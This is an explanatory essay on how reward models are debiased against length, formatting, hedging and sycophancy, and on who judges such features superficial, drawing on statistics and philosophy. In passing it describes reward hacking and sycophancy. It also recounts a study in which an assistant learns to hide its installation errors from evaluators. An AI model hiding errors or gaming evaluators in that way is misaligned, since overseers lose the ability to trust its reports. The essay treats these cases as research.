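# Who decides which response features are superficial when reward models are trained to ignore them

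## Reward models and the features they are trained to ignore

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores in training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones rarer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to a question about grief or French grammar, so developers collect comparisons instead. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model learns to predict such choices for answers that no annotator has seen.

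Annotators' choices correlate with many features of a response. If the winning answers in the data were mostly the longer ones, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores will start to pad its answers. Developers therefore often train reward models to ignore features they regard as superficial, such as length, formatting, politeness, a confident tone, hedging (wording that marks a claim as uncertain) or deference to the user. Whether these features are superficial depends on what makes an answer good, and people disagree about that. The disagreement is easy to miss because it arises in a few steps that look purely technical.

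### From comparisons to a trained language model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next they train the reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

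P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The predicted probability that A is preferred to another answer is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. This loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the winner leads by two points and 2.13 for one in which it trails by two.

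A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, called the reward head. The lower layers turn the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and the reward head takes a weighted sum of that list. One of the correction methods below changes only those weights.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. That ambiguity is harmless, but a worse one is that many different scoring rules can fit the same choices. If every thorough answer in a dataset is also long, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for length predict the same labels, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that under such ambiguity, preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from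 a relevant one. In practice, the designer then has to decide between them, where the designer is whoever chooses the data, the training method and the tests.

In the last stage the reward model trains the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities so as to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

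where x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL a measure of how far the new model has drifted from the starting one. The constant β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution: the ideal new model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Small bonuses therefore matter a good deal. With β at 0.1, take two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, one of which scores 0.1 higher because it has headings. At the optimum it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With a bonus of 0.5 it becomes 148 times as likely. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but this is the direction in which they push.

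Developers also use reward models without reinforcement learning. They may generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), or have the reward model label new preference pairs and then train the language model directly on those pairs. Either way, a bias in the scores carries over to the selected answers or the trained model.

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the reward to raise the score without getting better at the intended task. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of such a flaw, using two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is long, has bold type and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a public reward model, scores the false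 one at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. That difference is equivalent to a predicted preference of only 50.4% for the false answer, but a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found that even these models still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests).

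### What it means to ignore a feature

The formal target is invariance. A reward is invariant to a feature Z if

r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever y and y′ differ only in Z.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an invariant reward model therefore predicts a preference of exactly 50% between two such answers, for every prompt. Wang and colleagues write the same condition in causal inference terms as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the feature had taken the value z.

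The word "only" in the definition is hard to satisfy. A 300-word answer and a 100-word answer almost never differ in length alone, since the extra 200 words contain something, even if it is just repetition. Wang and colleagues concede that it is very hard to produce a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. The definition also leaves Z unspecified. Z could be the number of exclamation marks or the number of factual errors, and the definition gives a designer no basis for choosing between them. Wang and colleagues say that their method lets a model learn "true" causality, but they are more candid than most of this literature and add in a footnote that "true" here represents the user's belief about what is true. The user is presumably whoever applies the method.

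Designers have four main ways of imposing the condition, and each requires them to supply different things.

### Pairs that teach a tie

The most direct way to train a reward model to ignore a feature is to take an answer, rewrite it so that only that feature changes, and label the two versions a tie. The loss for a tied pair is −½[log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)], where d is the difference in score, and it is smallest when d is zero. The designer has to choose the feature, provide the rewrites and decide how much weight to give ties relative to ordinary pairs.

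Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue that designers cannot list every spurious feature in advance, so their method, Crome, lists the features that matter rather than the spurious ones. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and a few "causal" attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance, and they treat everything else as spurious. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the causal attributes. The researchers give it a question with two candidate answers and ask for five mutually exclusive attributes needed to rate an answer, with importance scores that add up to one.

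Gemini then rewrites answers one attribute at a time. It improves a rejected answer on an attribute such as clarity, or worsens a preferred one, under instructions to change nothing else, and the better version is labeled "preferred". To make the tied pairs, Srivastava and colleagues take two existing answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label them equal, reasoning that two irrelevant answers should score the same whatever their style. Of all these pairs, they keep those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction missed the label by more than 0.2. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original set of roughly 60,000 preference pairs.

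On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, the version of Crome built on the Gemma-2-9B language model scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for an untreated reward model and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM. On held-out pairs from its own training source, Crome was no better than the untreated model (74.0% against 74.6%). Its gain comes from other kinds of pairs, and the value of that gain depends on how far one trusts the labels on those pairs.

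Crome does not use a list of features to ignore, but it still relies on a judgement about which features are superficial. In a worked example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and a language model gives the relevant attributes as accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Format and conciseness receive a quarter of the weight, although the paper elsewhere gives length, formatting and politeness as examples of spurious attributes. That is defensible because this user asked for a table, but it shows that the line between quality and surface changes from question to question, and that here a language model draws it. The tied pairs also enforce less than full invariance. Srivastava and colleagues explain that, from these pairs, the reward model learns to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, so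 bullet points can still raise the score of a relevant answer.

### A penalty on dependence

A designer without rewritten pairs can instead make the distribution of scores similar across different values of the feature. Wang and colleagues measure the feature in every training answer and sort the answers into bins, for example by length. They then compare the score distributions of each pair of bins, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, and add λ times the sum of these distances to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A larger λ pushes the model harder to give long and short answers the same distribution of scores. The designer chooses the feature, how to measure it, the bins and λ.

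Equal reward distributions for long and short answers are necessary for invariance to length but do not guarantee it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a reward model could give one point to long poems and short recipes and none to short poems and long recipes. If the data contained equal numbers of all four, half of the answers at each length would score one and half would score zero. The penalty would correct nothing because the two distributions would be identical, even though length would affect the score of every answer. The penalty can also take away credit for quality if longer answers in the data really are better on average. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming a causal diagram in which the part of an answer that length does not affect is also statistically independent of length. They tried a "conditional" variant that applies the penalty separately to preferred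 and rejected answers.

Their test on sycophancy shows how much the findings depend on what is measured. They built prompts in which the user proposes an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". They then put the words "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one 20% of the time. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty cut this to 62.6%, and the conditional variant to 19.8%. This is convincing evidence that the method can remove a planted correlation. But the designers chose to label the phrase "sycophancy", and in the template they print, the user's proposed answer is correct, so the phrase was true and arguably what an unsure user needed to hear.

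*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a more recent method in the same family, also treats length and sycophancy as representative spurious attributes. It adds the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to answers with probability 0.8 as a proxy for sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues applied the same penalty to demographic attributes, sorted into 60 bins, and it lowered their average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058. Few people would dispute that a reward should ignore a patient's race when the question is who gets a kidney. The penalty for length uses the same algebra, but ignoring length needs a separate justification.

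### Subtracting the feature's share

Other methods leave training unchanged and correct the scores afterwards. In the general form that Lamparth and colleagues give, a linear fit estimates how strongly the score r(x, y) rises with the feature Z(x, y). The score is then replaced by r(x, y) − g × Z(x, y), where g is the fitted coefficient.

An invented example shows the effect. A 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer to the same prompt scores 1.5. The lead of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted preference of 62% for the longer one. A designer now subtracts 0.004 per word, which takes 1.2 points from the long answer and 0.4 from the short one. The scores become 0.8 and 1.1, the order flips, and the predicted preference for the longer answer falls to 43%. Other rates give other verdicts on the same two texts:

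| Subtracted per word | 300-word answer | 100-word answer | Predicted preference for the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 57% |
| 0.0025 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.004 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 43% |

The effect of a length penalty depends on its rate. A common choice in the literature is a fixed 0.001 per character, or roughly 0.006 per English word. But reward models do not share a scale, so a fixed rate can be mild for one and drastic for another. In the leaf example, where 0.0156 points separated the two answers, the penalty for sixteen extra characters would exceed that gap.

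Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the rate from the data. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the feature. They use a local regression to predict the score from length alone, then subtract the prediction. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scored answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Over 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.02 to 9.22. The fixed penalty raised it by 2.18.

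The regression still assumes, as Huang and colleagues state openly, that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths. This means that long answers are on the whole no better than short ones. The regression removes bias where that holds, but where longer answers tend to contain more useful information, it also removes some of the credit for that information, because it attributes to length everything that rises with length. Shinoda and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which corrected models did better where the plainer answer was right and worse where the more elaborate one was.

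### Editing the scoring layer

Researchers can also intervene inside a reward model after it has been trained. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity tracks any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, they hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. In the leaf example, this puts the correct answer ahead. Fein and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method for biases simple enough to correct with a linear intervention.

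The most developed version is BiasReducer, which Liu, Miao and colleagues describe in *BIASREDUCER* (September 2026). It edits only the weights of the reward head. Liu and colleagues start from seven predefined attributes, which they gathered from earlier work on bias in reward models: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Because the list includes both confidence and hedging, it covers preferences for sounding sure and for sounding unsure.

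The first step is to find each attribute inside the model. Liu and colleagues train a small auxiliary network on the differences between the hidden representations of preferred and rejected answers, and reserve one coordinate in it for each attribute. Text measurements such as word count tell the coordinate what to track. For most attributes, rewritten answers with more or less of the feature also tell it which way is up. From this they compute a direction C in the hidden representation that varies along with the attribute, and change the weights w of the reward head to

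w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 1 the edited score no longer correlates linearly with the coordinate. Below 1 some of the old preference remains, and above 1 it reverses. At 1.5, for example, a reward that used to favour length disfavours it half as strongly.

To choose λ, Liu and colleagues try twelve values between 0.125 and 2 and take the one that changes the scores most without lowering the model's agreement with held-out preference labels by more than two percentage points. The correction therefore goes as far as this limit allows, even past the point of neutrality. For one reward model and one test set, the λ chosen for length was 1.5. For each new dataset, the program then picks up to four attributes, ranking them by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much the edit would change, without using data on which answers people preferred. A strong dependence counts as a reason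 to edit whether or not it is a mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested five public reward models on three benchmarks in which style and substance conflict. Average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard (from 52.5% to 60.8%), by 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict (from 32.8% to 50.8%) and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench (from 67.0% to 73.9%). Retraining the same models with RRM raised average accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively, although RRM did better for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench.

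The effect carried over to training. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote answers averaging 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. Its rated quality was 4.53 out of 10 with the edited reward and 4.29 with the original. For a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, quality was nearly the same (4.01 against 4.02), but the share of answers that an automatic judge called needlessly verbose fell from 70% to 55%.

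These gains are solid as the tests measure them. But the largest is on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built entirely from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. A reward model that simply scored shorter answers higher would do very well on it.

### Who names the features

In most of this work, the researchers themselves list the features that count as superficial, drawing largely on one another's papers. *SteerRM* (2026), another editing method, names length, verbosity, politeness and formatting as superficial attributes in its survey of earlier research, and gives references but no argument. A feature can become a standard entry in this way without anyone having argued that it is superficial.

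Researchers have begun to use language models instead of people to name the superficial features, as in Crome. *RewardExplainer* (2026) sampled 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and had a language model generate explanations of the scores. It filtered and merged these explanations into six "potential reward-hacking mechanisms", then used them to build new training data to correct the reward model. The six include redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty. A made-up percentage can fool a reward model, but a forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" tells the user more than one who says "it may rain". A correction aimed at the form of the sentence may affect informative percentages as well as made-up ones.

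*BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases in language models that judge between two answers, which are close relatives of reward models. A "teacher" model reads the judge's errors and its explanations of them, proposes candidate biases and tests whether each has a significant effect. The library of known biases grows with every round. These tests can show that a feature affects the judge's verdict, but not whether it should.

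### Where someone's judgement enters

The people who write the annotation guidelines make the first decision. They choose whether annotators should check facts or penalize a brusque tone, and every later stage inherits the result. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between an answer's causal attributes and its reward would stay the same with a different labeller. This seems safe enough for factual accuracy but is doubtful for politeness.

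The choice of candidate answers limits which preferences annotators can express. To label training data, Shinoda and colleagues, following Huang and colleagues, used reward models to rank five answers from a single language model for each of about 60,000 prompts, then kept the best and the worst. If all five answers hedge, the pair can't record a preference for or against hedging.

The definitions in the feature list matter as much as the names. Liu and colleagues describe the sycophancy attribute that BiasReducer corrects as a preference for responses that agree with or defer to the user instead of responding independently. They instruct their automatic judge to use a narrower definition, under which agreement is sycophantic only when the user's view is wrong or unsupported. A model that agrees with a user who is right is therefore sycophantic under the first definition but not the second.

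When a method relies on rewritten answers, the rewriting prompt determines what counts as differing "only in Z". Srivastava and colleagues cite Reber and colleagues, who found that language models asked to change one attribute often change others too, for instance by making the text more formal. Liu and colleagues reserve a separate coordinate to capture such side effects, and they use no rewrites for hedging.

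Someone has to choose the correction strength, whether it is set as λ, a rate per word or a budget of two percentage points, and the results are sensitive to that choice. When Liu and colleagues applied a single edit, the average gain on Arena-StyleConflict was 12.6 points at λ = 1 and 2.7 points at half that strength. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty directly to reinforcement learning, tried 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments), and found that the shorter answers also became overconfident.

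The benchmark, applied last, determines whether the correction counts as a success. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate quality. They instructed it not to raise the score just for greater length, headings, emoji, a confident tone, flattery or hedging disclaimers, which are nearly the same attributes that BiasReducer was meant to suppress. Srivastava and colleagues were less strict, telling their judge, GPT-4, to ignore style, formatting, length and politeness "unless these directly impact the clarity or usefulness of the core content". Most of the dispute over superficial features is about how often that exception applies.

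## What makes a feature superficial

A judge who must ignore formatting unless it makes an answer clearer has to know when it does. Reward model researchers seldom discuss this question. They call the unwanted features "spurious", a statistical term that suggests measurement. They use the word in at least three senses, and a feature can be spurious in one sense but legitimate in another.

### Three senses of "spurious"

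Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable, and a forecaster could still use one to predict the other.

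By this standard, many of the features that designers want to remove from preference data are not spurious. If annotators simply like bullet points, adding bullets to an answer and changing nothing else will lead more of them to choose it, so the bullets cause the choice, even if the reason is shallow. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense when a well-informed language model happens to write in bullets and annotators choose its answers for the information. A designer who stops rewarding bullets in that case is representing the annotators' preferences more accurately. But if the annotators do like bullets, the designer is overruling them, which may be right but needs a different justification.

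In its second sense, "spurious" describes a feature that adds nothing to what the other features already reveal about the true reward, meaning the score an answer deserves. Lamparth and colleagues build their formal definition on this idea. Take the true reward R, a list of features φ₁ to φₖ, and a collection μ of prompts and answers on which a designer checks the reward model. The feature φᵢ is spurious with respect to R on μ if

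E_μ[R | x, φ₁, …, φₖ] = E_μ[R | x, every φⱼ except φᵢ]

where x is the prompt and E_μ an average over μ. Someone who already knows the prompt and every other feature on the list cannot improve an estimate of the true reward by learning φᵢ as well. If the equation fails, φᵢ is "structurally relevant".

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features the designer thought to measure, and on which prompts and answers went into μ. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers to one prompt, 40 are complete and bulleted, 10 complete and plain, 10 incomplete and bulleted, and 40 incomplete and plain. The true reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one. If completeness is on the designer's list, bullets are spurious, because complete answers average 1 with or without them. If completeness is left off, bullets become structurally relevant, because bulleted answers average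 0.8 and plain ones 0.2.

Lamparth and colleagues treat their definition as the observable counterpart of a causal one, under which a spurious feature affects the true reward only through other features, if at all. They acknowledge that preference data do not fully identify the causal version. In their account, length affects the reward directly, because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, so under their definition it generally counts as relevant. Yet designers correct for length more often than for any other feature. The definition also requires answers that match on every feature but one. Such answers are scarce for features that designers count, such as bullet points, because a very short answer has no room for twenty of them.

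In the third and plainest sense, a spurious feature is one the designer does not want the model to use. Lamparth and colleagues remark that anyone who targets a feature for removal thereby declares it spurious, whether or not preference data could show that it is. Two 2026 papers begin their mathematics with features that someone has already sorted. *Selective Tie Learning*, by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, divides them into "core" and "spurious" and assumes that preferences depend only on the core. *Style-Debiased DPO* describes the same theory as a split between a causal part that concerns content and a spurious part that does not.

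How the designer sorts features also affects later training. Moya and colleagues train a language model on tied pairs of answers and show that the effect of each tie grows with tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's current scores for the two answers. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so the one of their two selection rules that needs less computation keeps the ties with the largest differences. This is efficient if the designer has sorted the features correctly. If the designer has labeled a useful feature "spurious", the same rule selects the pairs in which that feature adds most to the model's score.

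Some texts use all the senses at once. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, first calls the features "non-essential", then says they are named for their tendency to change when real-world data shift. It goes on to cite the statistical sense and finally defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. The last definition cannot be literally right, because a model would not learn to rely on an attribute that predicted nothing.

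### Four ways of justifying the word

Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers justify the label. They reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, which they found through a literature search and by adding 16 papers that an initial sample cited often. Only 12 of the 287 (4%) relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. The most common justifications were practical, and Bell and Wang group these into four "pragmatic frames", several of which could appear in the same paper.

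| Frame | A model should use only correlations that… | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Generalizability | hold for data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |

The papers cover machine learning in general, including image recognition, and they record the reasons researchers give in print, which may differ from how they actually decide. But the critique also applies to reward models, because each frame requires a further decision before a researcher can use it to judge whether a feature is superficial. To judge relevance, a researcher needs a description of the task. Bell and Wang show a photograph from a standard image collection in which an angler holds up a tench. Only the fish counts as relevant, because "tench" is among the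 available labels and "angler" is not. To judge generalizability, someone has to decide which future data matter, since no correlation holds in all possible data. To judge human-likeness, someone has to choose which humans to use as the standard, and psychologists have found substantial differences between societies even in visual perception. To judge harmfulness, a designer must decide, for instance, whether the pictures returned for a request for chief executives should reflect the world as it is or as it might become.

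Whether a feature seems superficial depends on how the designer describes the task. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, a designer who describes the task as conveying correct information will find the bullets irrelevant, but one who describes it as helping a person change a bicycle tyre will not. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) faces this difficulty with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It treats bold type and hash signs as stylistic shortcuts, but acknowledges that some such markers might be part of the expected answer format.

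A correlation between layout and preference can be dependable within one kind of task and still fail as a general rule, so whether a feature counts as generalizable depends on how many kinds of task are examined. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a search of RewardBench2, a test set for reward models with six kinds of task, for surface features that predict which answer is preferred. In the Focus subset, length and formatting dominated, and nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features reached significance, although the search may have lacked the right measures.

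Bullets do fairly well on the test of human-likeness. People comparing two sets of instructions may reasonably take layout into account, so a model that does the same resembles them. The model would fail the test if it gave layout far more weight than they do, or if the human in question were an examiner marking for content. On the test of harm, bullets in a packing list are fine, but in an answer about drug doses a tidy list can make a wrong figure look more reliable. A reward that ignored lists altogether might also disadvantage readers who struggle with dense paragraphs.

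In 2021, Gardner and colleagues proposed a purely statistical rule for language-understanding tasks that would spare designers from deciding which features are superficial. It treats every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests the idea on the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive review. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. A researcher would want to remove only the correlation with "pizza", but couldn't tell which one to remove from the correlations alone.

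A feature can also matter without correlating with the label. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation such as "wasn't". Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either word reverses it. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without domain knowledge. Even a causal test treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, so a researcher who wants a model to ignore negations but not adjectives must give an additional reason.

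The domain knowledge needed for restaurant reviews is easy to find, because every English speaker knows that "amazing" is praise. For a chatbot's answers, domain knowledge means knowing what makes an answer good.

### Why preference data cannot settle it

One might hope to get that knowledge from the annotators themselves by collecting enough comparisons. The argument that this will not work has four premises:

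1. A comparison records which answer an annotator chose, and leaves out why.
2. Annotators choose by how good each answer seems to them.
3. A feature can make an answer seem better by improving it or by misleading the reader about it.
4. Different mixtures of improvement and misleading predict exactly the same choices.

It follows that no number of comparisons will reveal how much of a feature's effect on choices is an effect on quality.

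Suppose bullet points improve an answer by q and inflate the reader's estimate of it by a further b. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reader prefers the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer with probability sigmoid(q + b). If bulleted versions win 60% of the time, q + b is about 0.41, but many pairs of values give that sum. Bullets could improve the answer without inflating the estimate (q = 0.41, b = 0), or inflate the estimate without improving the answer (q = 0, b = 0.41). They could also make the answer worse while readers still prefer it (q = −0.30, b = 0.71). More comparisons would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't separate q from b.

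Mathematicians have proved that choice data can be enough to recover a reward function, but the proof assumes that people choose by the true value. In the notation above, it sets b, the term in dispute, to zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of human choice identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data from it suffice to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The Bradley-Terry formula meets a version of this standard. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that if people choose by this formula, the choice probabilities for all possible pairs determine the value of every option, up to a constant added to all of them.

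Skalse and colleagues also consider leftover ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By this test, ambiguity about an added constant is harmless, but ambiguity about the split between q and b is not. The designer should leave the reward for bullets alone if q is 0.41 and remove it if q is zero, and the two resulting rewards would train different language models.

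Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when evaluators do not see everything. In their model, a person sees only some of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by the value expected under that belief:

P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

Here o and o′ are what the person observes of two attempts, G is the true value of an attempt, B turns observations into beliefs, and β measures how consistently the person chooses. The paper's example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. An evaluator who takes a log without errors as a good sign prefers the attempt with the hidden error, and training then teaches the assistant to hide errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator. A reader who cannot check a reference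 or a dose is in much the same position.

Lang and colleagues also find that if a designer knew exactly how evaluators form their beliefs, the same choices would reveal much more about true value. In some cases they would reveal all of it up to a constant, while in others a large ambiguity would remain. But the designer would have to learn how evaluators form their beliefs from something other than the choices.

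*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation is not enough to infer what people want from how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), in which R is what the person wants and p is the "planner", the more or less rational process that turns wants into actions. Any R is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable p. Someone who always picks the bulleted answer may want bullets and choose well, or detest bullets and choose as badly as possible. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the signs of p and R, and some absurd explanations are simpler than either. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which nobody can deduce from observation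 alone. They link this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Their theorem allows for any degree of irrationality, far more than anyone would attribute to a real annotator, and they note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. So some splits between q and b are more reasonable than others. Everyone can agree that the invented "autumn hormone" of the previous section misled readers who were impressed by it, but that is because they know something about leaves that they didn't learn from the preference labels.

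### Rewrites, experts and checkable answers

Real preference data fall well short of the ideal data in these proofs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states conditions for inferring cause and effect from real data. No hidden trait of the users may influence both what they are shown and what they choose, and every combination of features must have some chance of occurring. The first condition fails if medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. The second is hard to meet for completeness and brevity, because answers that are both complete and short are rare.

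Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how such overlaps affect accuracy. They took answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, generated artificial preference labels from a fixed mixture of the two ratings (one quarter and three quarters), and varied the correlation between the ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs in which the two ratings conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full original dataset is 0.63. A designer who tested only on data like the training set would notice little wrong. This fits the warning in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that a learned reward can score almost perfectly on held-out choices and still produce poor behaviour. More data from the same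 source may not help either. Moya and colleagues report that a model can keep relying on spurious features even with unlimited data, if those features either differ on average between preferred and rejected answers or correlate with the core features.

Controlled rewrites are the natural remedy, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend interventions of this kind. A researcher changes one feature of an answer, shows people both versions and records their choices. If the rewrite changes nothing else, a preference for bullets can't be a preference for something that usually accompanies them. But the experiment measures the feature's effect on the label, which is q + b. Adding a made-up reference may cause more readers to choose an answer, even though it makes the answer worse. Deleting a correct but unwelcome warning may have the same effect.

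Better-informed judges reduce b. A pharmacist with an hour to spare will not be fooled by a tidy list that gives the wrong dose. Labels from such experts, often called gold labels, are worth paying for wherever readers are likely to be fooled. But experts have their own tastes, and their standards may differ. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case from mental healthcare in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers under a shared rubric. The reliability of a single rating was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. A gold label therefore still reflects the judgement of someone the designer has chosen to trust.

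In mathematics and programming, a designer can sometimes check answers without a judge, by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code. These checks can show that bullet points don't make answers more correct, and that a reward model is mistaken when it prefers a wrong answer because it has them. I know of no better evidence that a feature is superficial. However, the checks can't distinguish between two correct proofs when one is easier to follow, and applying a result from algebra to a letter of condolence requires a further assumption.

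Researchers could also measure something other than preference, such as how many mistakes people make when they use a response. They could give half of a group of cooks the bulleted recipe and half the plain one, then count the mistakes each half makes while cooking. If bullets prevent mistakes, they improve the recipe, but this conclusion assumes that the point of a recipe is to help someone cook, which is a claim about what quality is.

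### What "true quality" could be

On the simplest view, quality is whatever people choose, so no feature that sways a choice can be superficial and the amount b is zero by definition. This fits poorly with *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or richer in emoji even when the information is about equally good, and the paper calls this bias "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". On the simplest view, there is nothing to disentangle. Even the speed of the reply, which *compar:IA* also lists as a possible influence, would count towards how good the answer is, and the made-up reference would be an improvement. A designer could still correct for correlations, but could never say that annotators had chosen badly.

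Many philosophers and economists therefore look to informed preferences rather than actual ones. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with care and were in a fit state to choose. On this view, a feature is superficial if it sways people only while they are ignorant or hasty. The made-up reference is superficial because it loses its appeal once someone looks it up, but bullet points might not be, since informed and careful readers might still prefer them.

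Asking what a fully informed reader would prefer can mislead, because such a reader would have no use for most answers. Someone who already knew all of tax law would prefer one line to a page of explanation. Peter Railton's version of the idea, in *Moral Realism* (1986), avoids this problem. Railton imagines a traveller who is dehydrated without knowing it and craves milk, which would make things worse. What is good for the traveller is what a fully informed version of the same person would want the actual traveller to drink. In the same way, a fully informed taxpayer would want their actual, confused self to get the page of explanation. Length can therefore be a virtue in an answer for a beginner even if no expert would want a long answer for themselves, which is a problem for designers who use experts' own preferences as gold labels. Philosophers still dispute whether full information is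 a coherent idea. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single point of view could take in everything relevant to a person's good.

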